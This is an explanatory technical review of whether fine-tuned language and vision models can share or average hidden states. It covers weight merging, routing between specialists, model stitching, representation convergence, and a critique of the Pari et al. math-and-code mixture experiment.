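Suppose the two-neuron network A is a base model, with first-layer weights (1, −1). Fine-tuning one copy changes these weights to (1.2, −1), and fine-tuning another changes them to (1, −1.1). At x = 2, the hidden states are (2.4, 0) and (2, 0), with an average of (2.2, 0). The base model's readout maps this average to 2.2, halfway between the two specialists' outputs. For a specialist to end up with B's arrangement, its first weight would have to move from 1 through 0 to −1 and its second weight the other way. Gradient descent wouldn't normally take this path, because the specialist would do worse on the task in between.

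Song and Zheng also argue that fine-tuning large models preserves the correspondence between hidden units that pretraining established. The formula from Bürgin and colleagues helps explain why. In fine-tuning, F is the base model's weight matrix and W is the learned change, so giving a neuron a completely new role requires a large W. LoRA's update has the same form. The specialists that Pari and colleagues mix keep the base model's exact attention weights, which holds the coordinates in place between the MLPs.

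This reasoning makes a change of coordinates unlikely but does not rule it out. A direct check is to compute the Procrustes rotation from the base model's hidden states to the specialist's. If the coordinates have stayed the same, this rotation should be close to the identity.

### Averaged weights and averaged features

Linear mode connectivity is too narrow a test for specialists because it compares losses on a single task. A mathematics model and a code model can have very different losses on the same text even if their coordinates match perfectly. Zhou and colleagues therefore look at the hidden states. They use the term "cross-task linearity" when the merged model's features at each layer approximately equal the average of the two specialists' features.

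Their tests cover MLPs fine-tuned on rotated handwritten digits, ResNet-18s fine-tuned on different classes of CIFAR-100, and published specialists based on vision transformers (ViTs) and on T5, a text model from Google. They measured the cosine of the angle between the merged model's features and the average of the two specialists' features, which is 1 if both point in the same direction. For comparison, they also measured the cosine between the two specialists' features. To see whether the sizes matched as well, they divided the length of the merged features along the direction of the average by the length of the average. In the last layers, the first cosine and the length ratio were usually close to 1, even where the two specialists' features clearly differed.

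One of their experiments comes close to mixing layer outputs. They ran an image through two ViT specialists, averaged the hidden states after block 9 of 12, and passed the result to the base model's remaining blocks without training a stitching layer. The combined model performed comparably on both specialists' tasks. With features from only one specialist, it could do only that specialist's task. The base model's late blocks could therefore use an untranslated average of the two models' hidden states, which is direct evidence that the coordinates matched. However, the experiment used image classifiers and mixed hidden states at only one point.

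Zhou and colleagues partly explain cross-task linearity by how close the specialists are. Let f be one number that the network computes, and expand it to second order around the base weights. The constant and linear terms come out the same whether one averages the weights or the results, so the difference comes from the curvature:

|f(a θ_A + (1 − a) θ_B) − a f(θ_A) − (1 − a) f(θ_B)| ≤ ½ a (1 − a) λ ‖θ_A − θ_B‖² + higher-order terms

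Here λ is an upper bound on the curvature of f at the base weights. The approximation is good if f has little curvature and the specialists are close together. Doubling the distance between them quadruples the bound on the error. Changes that both specialists share cancel out of the main term. The bound alone cannot show that the error is small in a real network, but the measured errors correlated strongly with it.

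Cross-task linearity was weaker when the models had little pretraining. Zhou and colleagues varied the pretraining of a ResNet-18 from 0 to 20 epochs (passes through the data), and the merged features moved closer to the average of the two models' features as pretraining increased. Even at 0 epochs, the two copies started from the same random weights, so a common starting point is not enough without pretraining. The match was also worse when the fine-tuning data was less like the pretraining data. Neither the similarity of the two fine-tuning datasets nor the length of fine-tuning, up to 20 epochs, made much difference, but more extreme fine-tuning can make merges collapse. Zhou and colleagues left a full study of large language models to future work.

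In *SE-Merging*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged eight image specialists by adding all their task vectors, each scaled by 0.3, to the base model. For every image, they compared the merged model's features with those of eight other models, each made by adding just one of the scaled task vectors to the base. In two ViTs of different sizes, the closest match at the last layer was nearly always the model for the image's own task, compared with one time in eight by chance.

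This finding and the idea that merged features are an average can both hold if each specialist mainly changes the features of images from its own task. In Chen and colleagues' plot for a car specialist and a scene specialist, the car specialist left the features of scene images near those of the base model. Adding the car specialist's task vector would then barely change the scene specialist's features. However, the closest of eight may still not be a close match, and the comparison used weakened versions of the specialists.

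Averaging the outputs of corresponding layers is meaningful for two specialists fine-tuned from the same well-pretrained base model, because a given direction in the residual stream starts with the same meaning in both. If such a mixture fails, arbitrary coordinates are an unlikely cause. Other possible causes include information that one specialist has lost, or late layers that have come to depend on changes in their own model's earlier layers.

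## Models with different pretraining data or objectives

Two models with "the same pretraining" may have started from the same checkpoint, such as a common base model, or they may have learned separately from the same or similar data. Models that share a checkpoint have the same coordinates at the start of fine-tuning. Models trained separately on similar data may learn similar features, but each can still represent them in its own coordinates.

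Text embedding models turn a whole text into one vector. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that different models produced for the same text. All the vectors had 768 entries, but models built on different transformers, such as T5 and BERT, had very different coordinates. The average cosine between their vectors was between −0.03 and 0.04, so the vectors were almost perpendicular. Three models built on BERT partly shared coordinates. Their average cosine was between 0.38 and 0.68, and the vector for the same text was almost always the closest of 8,192 candidates.

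Starting from the same BERT checkpoint would explain the higher scores, since sharing an architecture is not enough. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) compared BERT models that had the same architecture, data and objective but different random starting weights. When they tried to pair the layers of two such models by comparing raw weights, the pairings looked random.

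For some objectives, even training on identical data provably would not determine the coordinates. Contrastive models such as CLIP learn from captioned images by giving an image and its own caption a higher dot product than mismatched pairs. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the training loss is the same for every rotation.

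### Translating through the vocabulary

Language models with the same tokenizer do have one set of coordinates in common, the token scores in their predictions. Dar and colleagues use the vocabulary as a bridge. Let h_A be a hidden state in model A, written as a row, and let E_A be the matrix that turns A's final hidden states into one score per token. Multiplying h_A by E_A gives a list of token scores, and the pseudo-inverse of B's matrix, written E_B⁺, turns this list into a vector of B's width:

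h_B ≈ h_A E_A E_B⁺

The map E_A E_B⁺ from model A's hidden states to model B's needs no training, and the models can have different widths. Suppose B is a copy of A with its residual stream rotated by R, so that h_B = h_A R and E_B = Rᵀ E_A. If the rows of E_A are linearly independent, the map recovers the rotation exactly, because E_A E_B⁺ = E_A E_A⁺ R = R.

Translating hidden states is much less reliable between models trained separately. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of GPT-2 small to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then fed these layers translated hidden states from the larger GPT-2 medium. In 3 of 11 runs, the joined model reached about 70% accuracy when the hidden states came from the upper layers of GPT-2 medium. The other runs did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing. A hidden state also contains information, such as a word's role in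 the sentence, that may not relate to token scores in the same way in both models.

The same projection into the vocabulary worked better for comparing weights. When Dar and colleagues applied it to the weights of the separately trained BERT models, they found that layers tended to match at the same depth. The models therefore had similar content at similar depths, which was not visible in the raw coordinates.

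### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Another way to avoid arbitrary coordinates is to describe each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, calls this a relative representation. If z is the hidden state for the input and z_1 to z_k are the hidden states for the anchors in the same model, the relative representation is

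r = ( cos(z, z_1), cos(z, z_2), …, cos(z, z_k) )

Take two anchors and hidden states with two entries. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, which turns (u, v) into (−v, u):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| New input | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Relative representation of the new input | (0.8, 0.96) | (0.8, 0.96) |

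All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosines are dot products. For example, the second cosine in B is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, as in A. The rotation cancels for any vectors, because (R z)ᵀ(R z_1) = zᵀRᵀR z_1 = zᵀz_1 and R doesn't change lengths, so the two models' relative representations are the same and averaging them leaves them unchanged. Averaging the two raw hidden states for the new input gives (0.1, 0.7), whose cosines with A's anchors are about 0.14 and 0.88, so A's next layer would receive a quite different input.

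Like CKA, relative representations are unaffected by a uniform change of scale but are affected by uneven stretching. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) explains that the relative representations of two real models roughly agree if the models have the same geometry. An ordinary pretrained layer can't use these lists of similarities directly, because it takes hidden states in its own coordinates as input. The receiving layers must be trained to use relative representations, after which they can take them from another network without a new stitching layer. To keep the existing layers, one can instead fit a direct translation using the anchors as matched pairs, which Moschella also studies.

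### Stitching vision models with different training

A trained stitching layer can join models that have very little training in common. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four 24-layer vision transformers in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*. CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned images. SigLIP 2 was also trained on images and text, but with a different matching loss and extra tasks such as captioning. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images, without text, to produce consistent features for different crops of the same image. DINOv3 is a later model of the same kind.

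Mai and colleagues joined the models after layer 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 or 22, and trained only the stitch. In most tests this was a small MLP. They compared direct matching and task loss matching with a third objective, final matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce B's final features. With h_A and h_B for the two models' hidden states for one image at the stitch, it minimises

‖Tail_B(S(h_A)) − Tail_B(h_B)‖²

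Direct matching brought the translated hidden states very close to B's own, but the difference grew much larger as they passed through B's remaining layers, especially when the stitch was at an early layer. Mai and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers accumulate and amplify small mismatches. Direct matching also gives errors in every direction equal weight, although B's upper layers may be far more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

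On fMoW, a set of satellite images in 62 categories, a simple classifier using SigLIP 2's final features was 53.5% accurate. With DINOv2's lower layers stitched into SigLIP 2, accuracy was 45–51% after direct matching and 51–56% after final matching. Task loss matching from a random start reached only 25.1% at layer 2, probably because the training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers. Final matching followed by task loss matching worked best.

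The next table gives fMoW accuracy with this recipe. As a control, Mai and colleagues put the same kind of stitch inside a single model and trained it the same way.

| Lower layers → upper layers | Stitch at layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 (control) | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 (control) | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → CLIP (control) | 63.1% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
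| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 68.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 65.8% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

DINOv2 scored 46.7% without a stitch and 69.9% with a control stitch at layer 22, so most of the improvement comes from training an extra layer on the task. Compared with the better control, the joined DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 models gained about 2 points at layer 22 and 6 to 8 points at layer 14. They also beat both controls on two other classification datasets and a segmentation task, except in two cases on aircraft photographs, where they fell slightly short.

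When the models were joined at layer 18 or 22, DINOv2's upper layers performed worse on top of CLIP's lower layers than on top of DINOv2's own. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak lower half may discard information that the upper half cannot recover. CLIP's upper layers worked well with DINOv2's lower ones, which fits this explanation.

Smith and colleagues found that stitches trained on class labels can succeed even when the models don't share information. To test whether stitching requires data from the task, Mai and colleagues trained the layer-22 stitch by final matching on 1.1 million general images, without labels. With a simple classifier on top, its fMoW accuracy was within a point of that of a stitch trained on fMoW images. This is good evidence that the models share information, though it is usable only through a trained stitch.

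These experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the four models also differ in objective and starting weights. A controlled test would start two copies from identical random weights, pretrain them on different data with the same objective, and exchange their hidden states directly. The closest evidence so far is Zhou and colleagues' finding that cross-task linearity was weaker in models with little pretraining, but that experiment varied the amount of pretraining rather than the data.

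### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a common representation, a statistical model of the world that produced their data. They reason that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, that larger models should be more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions.

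They support this with a result about an idealised contrastive model f, which learns whether two observations tend to occur together. At its optimum,

⟨f(x_a), f(x_b)⟩ = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b)) ] + c

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, P(x_a, x_b) is the probability of seeing the two observations close together, and c is a constant. If images and text both record the same events without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both. An image model and a text model would then have the same dot products, up to a constant.

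Huh and colleagues tested real models on 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they measured how much its nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for better language models but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise, or weak agreement.

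Successful translation is stronger evidence. Jha and colleagues trained translators between pairs of text embedding models without any matched examples, using a million texts for each model and no text in common. They trained the translated vectors to be hard to tell from the target model's own, to keep the same dot products with one another, and to return to the original vectors when translated back. On new texts of the same kind, the translated vector was closest to the correct target among 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases. The translators did not work as well on every kind of text, and on medical records this rate fell as low as 1% for one pair.

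Gupta and colleagues found an even simpler relation between separately trained CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA models. After subtracting the mean, a single rotation or reflection approximately mapped one model's image vectors to another's. The same map, fitted only to images, also worked for text. Contrastive training acts on dot products between these final vectors, so the relation may not hold for a language model's intermediate hidden states.

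The critics mostly dispute how much of the geometry is shared. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. When they searched for the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million image–text pairs instead of 1,024, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Recent language models also no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Two language models can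 therefore have much more in common than a language model and a vision model do.

Some of this similarity may come from the models' architectures rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes this to similar architectures processing inputs in similar ways even before training.

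Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that global convergence remains an open possibility. They show that the correction for chance can remove a real trend when applied to the best score over all pairs of layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but at fixed depths the corrected trend in language-model size kept its sign. They also attribute part of the fall in neighbour overlap to the test becoming finer as the collection grows.

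Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that one cannot assess a claim of convergence or a similarity score without stating which transformations are allowed.

### What convergence would mean for averaging

Suppose the hypothesis were exactly true for two language models of the same width, so that every pair of inputs had the same dot product in both. Some rotation or reflection R would then turn each hidden state x in A into the corresponding hidden state xR in B. A perfect translation would exist, but averaging without it would give

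½ (x + xR)

For an arbitrary rotation in hundreds of dimensions, x and xR are nearly perpendicular. A's next layer would receive x at half strength plus an equally long vector in directions that have other meanings for that layer. Normalisation would restore the overall length but not remove the unwanted vector. Translating B's hidden state with Rᵀ before averaging gives ½ (x + xRRᵀ) = x. If the same R worked at every depth, one could build it into B's weights in advance and average the two models' outputs without a separate translator.

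If the models match only in which inputs are neighbours, even this is not guaranteed. The distances can differ while the neighbours stay the same, so there may be no rotation or other linear map that turns one set of hidden states into the other. A nonlinear map might still work, but it would need testing with the receiving layers in place.

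## The math-and-code experiment

In November 2024, Pari and colleagues made the most direct claim that separately fine-tuned models cannot share hidden states. They argued that such models remain "fundamentally incompatible" internally, even if they started from the same base model. Pari repeated the conclusion unchanged in a 2025 MIT thesis, *Improving and Analyzing Model Merging Methods for Adaptation*.

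Pari and colleagues describe what is missing as "compatible specialization", which means that models have different skills and a common way to exchange information. A mathematician and a biologist could model a disease together, but not if one speaks only Hindi and the other only German. The definition does not specify how to measure compatibility. Pari and colleagues use CKA, so when they call two models less compatible, they often mean that the models' CKA is lower, not that a mixture of the two works less well.

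### Two specialists and a mixture

The experiment fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) on math word problems and another on code, changing only the MLPs. It then tested mixtures of the two on GSM-Hard, a dataset that requires both math and coding. In two further tests, both models were fine-tuned on coding datasets, and the mixture had to adapt to another coding dataset.

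The simplest mixture gives each model's MLP a fixed share at every layer. A more flexible version has a single router after the first attention layer that sets the shares for each token, and every layer uses those shares. Full routing gives every layer its own router, and another version adds the base model's MLP as a third expert. Adapting a mixture to new data trains only the routers.

Every score is the cross-entropy loss in predicting the next token of held-out text. A lower loss means the model gave the actual text a higher probability. The loss doesn't measure how many problems the model could solve.

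### What happened as the specialists trained

The math and code models each kept improving in their own domain. The loss of their fixed-share mixture on GSM-Hard fell quickly at first, then slowly rose. Meanwhile, the CKA between the two models fell on both GSM-Hard and OpenWebText, which represents GPT-2's pretraining data. A plot of the mixture's loss against CKA is therefore U-shaped.

At the start of training, both specialists are still the base model, so their CKA is exactly 1 and they mix perfectly, but the mixture has no new skills. The specialists must diverge somewhat for mixing to be worthwhile, but Pari and colleagues conclude that as they diverge further, the harm eventually outweighs the benefit of the added skill.

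The U shape is weak evidence for this. Because CKA fell as training went on, plotting the loss against CKA is much like plotting it against training time. The distance between the two models' weights also tends to grow during training, so a plot of the loss against that distance could look just as convincing.

The loss could also rise without any conflict between the representations. For an input x to some layer, let b be the output of the base model's MLP, and let u_A and u_B be the changes that fine-tuning made to this output in the two specialists. Then E_A(x) = b + u_A and E_B(x) = b + u_B, and the mixture is

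y = b + a u_A + (1 − a) u_B

Each change helps with the combined task but may also do some damage, because a math specialist can forget things about code. The useful part may grow faster early in training, and the damage may grow faster later. The mixture's loss would then fall and rise again even if both models used the same coordinates. Tracking each specialist's own loss on GSM-Hard would be a good control. If those losses start rising at the same time as the mixture's, mixing is probably not the cause of the rise.

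*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) found a similar rise and fall without mixing layer outputs. Specialist models for code, science and fiction started from one Pythia checkpoint, and a trained router mixed only their final token scores, which have the same meaning in every model. The mixture's loss was 17.7% below the base model's after 5,000 steps of specialist training, but only 14.7% below after 20,000.

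In five of six cases, Kumaresan's specialists did slightly worse than the base model outside their own domain. Mixing them equally gave a loss 1.2% higher than the best single specialist's, while the trained router's loss was 7.7% lower. The router avoided most of the damage by sending nearly all the text from each domain to the matching specialist. A router can't do this to the same degree on GSM-Hard, where a single problem needs both math and coding skills.

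The comparison is imperfect because, with such one-sided routing, the later decline in Kumaresan's mixture may come from specialists overfitting their own training data. Such overfitting doesn't explain Pari and colleagues' result, since their specialists kept improving on held-out text from their own domains. For merged weights, *Model Merging* (2026) offers a further explanation that doesn't involve CKA. It attributes the lack of benefit from longer training to task vectors drifting away from the direction that would improve all the tasks together.

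### Giving the router more choices

More flexible mixtures did better on all three tasks. Routers beat fixed shares, separate routers for each layer beat a single one, and adding the base model as an expert improved results further.

It may seem odd that the base model helps, since it has neither specialist's new skills. The algebra suggests a reason. If r_0 is the base model's share, the shares add up to 1 and the output is

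y = r_0 b + r_A (b + u_A) + r_B (b + u_B) = b + r_A u_A + r_B u_B

Without the base model, r_A + r_B must equal 1. Including the base model allows a smaller sum, so the router can reduce both changes when neither is useful.

But the sum can never exceed 1, so a softmax router can't apply both the full math change and the full code change to a token that needs both, even if the two models are perfectly compatible. Task arithmetic can add both task vectors at full strength. Some of the apparent incompatibility could therefore come from the mixing rule.

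Pari and colleagues also tried multi-layer routing, which lets a router choose MLPs from other depths. At layer 4, for example, the two-layer version chooses among both models' MLPs from layers 4 and 5, and the three-layer version adds those from layer 6. The two-layer version did clearly better than ordinary routing, but adding a third layer helped little more.

They connect this plateau to CKA, which was higher between layers at similar depths than between layers further apart. But adding more options of the same kind often brings diminishing returns, and the third layer's MLPs may have offered little that the other four did not. A trained router can also give an unhelpful expert almost no weight, so performance could plateau whether the added option was harmful or just useless.

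### Routing compared with fine-tuning

Training the base model directly on the adaptation data worked better than routing between specialists:

| Task | Loss with routing | Loss with fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and code | 1.17 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| First coding task | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Second coding task | 1.36 | 1.01 | 0.35 |

A difference of 0.13 means that the fine-tuned model gave the actual next token about 14% more probability, as a geometric average, and a difference of 0.35 means about 42% more. Pari and colleagues don't specify which router produced these losses. In a separate comparison, standard routing had a loss of 1.30 on math and code, so the loss of 1.17 presumably comes from one of the more flexible versions.

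The experiment shows that fine-tuning is better for someone who has the adaptation data and the resources to fine-tune. It is much weaker evidence about why routing did worse. Fine-tuning adjusts about 57 million weights in the 12 MLPs, whereas the linear routers have tens of thousands at most. With so few weights to adjust, routing would probably do worse even if the specialists were fully compatible.

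The sizes of the differences don't fit the divergence explanation very well either. I would expect a math model and a code model to diverge more than two coding models, yet their difference from fine-tuning was the smallest of the three. Losses on different datasets are hard to compare, so I would not put much weight on this pattern.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The case for incompatibility has three premises:

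1. Specialists' representations diverge as they train.
2. Layers at distant depths also have different representations.
3. Layers with low CKA cannot have their outputs combined in a simple way.

*RECALL* (2025) also supports the claim that specialists diverge. It compared models that started from the same weights and learned different tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering reading-comprehension questions. The lower layers stayed similar while the deeper ones diverged considerably, as measured by a similarity score other than CKA.

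How far specialists diverge depends on how they are trained. Pari and colleagues used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the specialists and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the fine-tuning baseline. A tenfold higher rate usually moves the weights further in the same number of steps, so a lower rate might have delayed the point where mixing got worse. Freezing the attention weights probably kept the specialists closer together than full fine-tuning would have. Later studies of training length give a better idea of how much these choices matter.

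Distant layers do differ in their outputs, but fine-tuning is not the main reason. Pari and colleagues found the same pattern within each specialist, where nearby layers had similar outputs and distant layers did not, yet the layers within a specialist work together without difficulty. Multi-layer routing also reached only two layers up in a 12-layer model, so it did not test mixtures of distant layers.

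The premise that low CKA prevents simple combination is the weakest one, because every transformer already adds the outputs of MLPs at different depths to the same residual stream, however dissimilar they are. If one MLP writes (u, 0) and another writes (0, v), where u and v are uncorrelated features, their CKA is 0. Their average is (u/2, v/2), and the next layer can still read both features from it at half strength. CKA also misses conflicts between outputs, since it stays the same when one output is rotated or its sign is flipped.

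Testing this premise properly requires changing the similarity of two specialists while keeping their skills about the same. Pari and colleagues came closest when they mixed pretraining data into the specialists' training to make them more compatible. Routing then had a loss of 1.35, slightly worse than the 1.30 without the extra data. Giving the router a second layer instead brought the loss to 1.28. They report only the losses for this test, so we can't tell whether the extra data made the specialists more similar. If it did, greater similarity failed to help, but otherwise the test provides no evidence about similarity.

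### Putting a specialist's outputs into its base model

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) ran a base model and its specialist on the same text, then replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads and MLPs in the base model with the specialist's, without translating them. The main base model was Pythia with 410 million parameters, which has 384 heads and 24 MLPs. Each of its specialists was trained on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) or PubMedQA (biomedical questions).

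The next table shows what share of the specialist's improvement the base model gained from the replacements. Asiaee measured improvement by the log-probability of the reference answer, including the token that marks its end.

| Dataset | 5 components replaced | 16 components replaced | Part of the improvement due to the end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 93% | 98% | 89% |
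| PubMedQA | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

Replacing all 408 components recovered about 100% on every dataset, but this is an easy test because it leaves little of the base model in use except its embeddings and the final steps that produce token scores. Replacing five components is more informative, because the other 403 must work with a mixture of the two models' outputs.

Much of what the MMLU and PubMedQA specialists learned was when to end their answers, so their results look more impressive than they are. The MMLU specialist still answered at about chance level, and the PubMedQA specialist predicted "yes" for 99.7% of the test questions. GSM8K is closer to the kind of skill that people want to combine. Its answers are much longer, and the improvement was spread over more components.

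Asiaee also found that some replacements do serious harm. In a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of PubMedQA answers by 5.3 nats, but replacing the three components whose outputs had changed most lowered it by 4.2 nats. Replacing three components chosen by their individual effects recovered 76% of the improvement. The harmful changes probably depend on other changes that the replacement left out.

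Base layers can therefore use some, but not all, of a specialist's outputs directly. The experiment did not measure CKA, and it combined a specialist with its base rather than with another specialist. It also replaced outputs that the specialist had computed from its own hidden states, whereas Pari and colleagues' experts had to process mixed hidden states.

The paper's own results show only that, in one small model with two specialists at a time, simple mixtures stopped benefiting from further specialist training after some point. This is a narrower claim than fundamental incompatibility, since the cause could be diverging representations, forgotten skills, the limits of the mixing rule or some combination.

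### Whether models should communicate in language

Pari and colleagues conclude that models should exchange information through a common space such as language rather than through hidden states. They compare this with open-source software, where programmers use a library through its inputs and outputs rather than merging its internals into their own code. They think a router should read descriptions of the available models and choose the ones that suit the task, which they expect will require reinforcement learning. They also reject translating between hidden states as a general solution, because a large collection of models would need an adapter for every combination.

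They suggest this for future work and did not test it. Their experiments compare methods of mixing layer outputs against each other and against fine-tuning, so the results don't show that exchanging text would do better.

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) made that comparison. Ramesh and Li stopped model B partway through its layers, replaced the hidden state of its last token with one from model A, and let B continue. In one test, A's prompt placed a person at a landmark, and B had to name the country. With two copies of the same model, the replacement worked almost as well as giving one model both prompts, and better than having A write B a message.

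On reasoning benchmarks, Ramesh and Li's method did up to 27% better than a debate in which each model read the other's answer and then revised its own. It used less than a quarter of the debate's computation and needed no training for the specific task. This is good evidence against a general rule that models should communicate only in language.

Ramesh and Li's results are less of a challenge to the finding about mixtures. In their tests with two copies of one model, replacing B's hidden state with A's worked better than averaging or adding the two. They suggest that a replacement is the kind of vector B's layers normally receive, while an average or a sum may not be. They also exchanged only one vector at one depth, whereas Pari and colleagues mixed outputs for every token at every layer.

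*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar pattern. One model read a passage containing the answer to a question, and another read the same passage with the answer blanked out. When both were copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, copying hidden states from the first model into the second let the second recover answers without any training, although the researchers had to supply the right position in the text and choose a suitable layer. All their attempts to share internal states between different model families failed. Two specialists fine-tuned from one base model fall between identical copies and unrelated models, so how well they can exchange hidden states should depend on how far fine-tuning has moved them apart.

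## How much fine-tuning, and on what, makes specialists incompatible

Most of the evidence on how training length and task affect compatibility comes from weight merging, because merged models are quick to build and researchers can test many combinations. How well it carries over to mixed outputs depends on how far apart the specialists are. For two MLPs in equal shares, again leaving out σ and the constant terms, the merged block minus the mixture of outputs is

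−¼ (D_A − D_B) (U_A − U_B) h

Both differences grow as the specialists move apart, so doubling the distance between them roughly quadruples this term. Within one layer, merging the weights of two lightly trained specialists therefore gives almost the same result as mixing their outputs. With heavily trained specialists, this term alone can make a merge fail, but it doesn't arise when their outputs are mixed.

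### Training length in vision models and T5

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether better specialists make better merges. They fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on eight image classification tasks and T5-Base on seven language tasks, for 2 to 2,048 steps. Each merge combined either all the vision specialists or all the language specialists trained for the same number of steps.

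They used plain averaging, task arithmetic, and methods that edit the task vectors before merging. TIES removes the small entries from each task vector, then averages the remaining entries that have the majority sign. DARE removes entries at random and scales up the rest.

Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the fully fine-tuned vision specialists' accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but most of their merges became less accurate. The table compares merges after 2,048 steps with merges at the best training length, which is in brackets.

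| Merging method | Full fine-tuning, best length | Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | LoRA, best length | LoRA, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9% (2,048) | 65.9% | 65.4% (128) | 60.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256) | 69.8% | 67.0% (128) | 61.1% |
| TIES | 75.8% (256) | 73.8% | 66.9% (128) | 50.7% |
| DARE | 72.6% (256) | 69.6% | 64.7% (64) | 58.8% |

The T5 specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same period, while every merging method except plain averaging lost at least 2.4 points. The same pattern appeared in T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in a larger vision transformer. Plain averages of fully fine-tuned models lost less accuracy, but they were less accurate than the other merges.

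Stopping each specialist separately worked better still. Horoi and colleagues ended each T5 specialist's training when its validation accuracy stopped improving, after 485 steps on average. These specialists were as accurate as those trained for 2,048 steps (82.3% versus 82.0%), but merging them with task arithmetic gave 75.0% accuracy instead of 70.1%.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. They ranked the training images by difficulty, measured by how wrong the model was about them early in fine-tuning. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per dataset, each without some of the images, and compared confidence on each image between models that had trained on it and models that had not. For the hardest images this difference grew from 0.21 at step 256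 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for the easiest it never exceeded 0.01. More than half of the images that the specialists got right and the merged models got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

This last result only weakly supports their explanation, because almost any damage to a model would first affect the images that are hardest for it. Removing the hardest images from the training data also made the merges worse.

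Another possibility is that the task vectors become too long. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of weights with conflicting signs barely rose, from 7.8% to 8.0%, while what Horoi and colleagues call the variance of the weight changes rose more than sixfold. Their formula does not subtract the mean, so it measures the size of the changes and would rise even if all eight specialists had changed in the same way. But size cannot be the whole explanation either, because they retuned the scaling factor of task arithmetic for every merge and so could have shrunk longer task vectors. A single factor cannot, however, correct for differences in length between the task vectors.

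One of their experiments mixed outputs instead of merging weights. They used the vision models' LoRA adapters as experts, with a router at every linear layer that chose two experts for each token. They then trained the routers and adapters together on all eight tasks for 4,000 steps. Final accuracy was 85.1% starting from adapters trained for 2,048 steps, and 87.3% starting from adapters trained for 256. Even adapters trained for 4 steps were a better starting point than those trained for 2,048. This fits the U-shaped curve that Pari and colleagues found. However, because the adapters kept training, the experiment shows which adapters are the best starting point, not how well the outputs of fixed specialists combine.

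### A different result for newer language models

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) asked the same question about Qwen3.5, Alibaba's family of language models. They trained specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety with QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a base model stored at 4-bit precision. For each specialist, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss, then saved checkpoints ranging from a quarter of that number of steps to five times that number.

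Plain averaging worked best with specialists whose training stopped before their own optimum. When training ran to five times the optimal length, the averaged models lost 14 to 23 points across the four domains other than safety. In the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on math problems fell from 64.8% with the shortest training to 20.3% with the longest. With TIES, accuracy on the same problems rose from 60.3% with the shortest training to 66.7% at three times the optimum.

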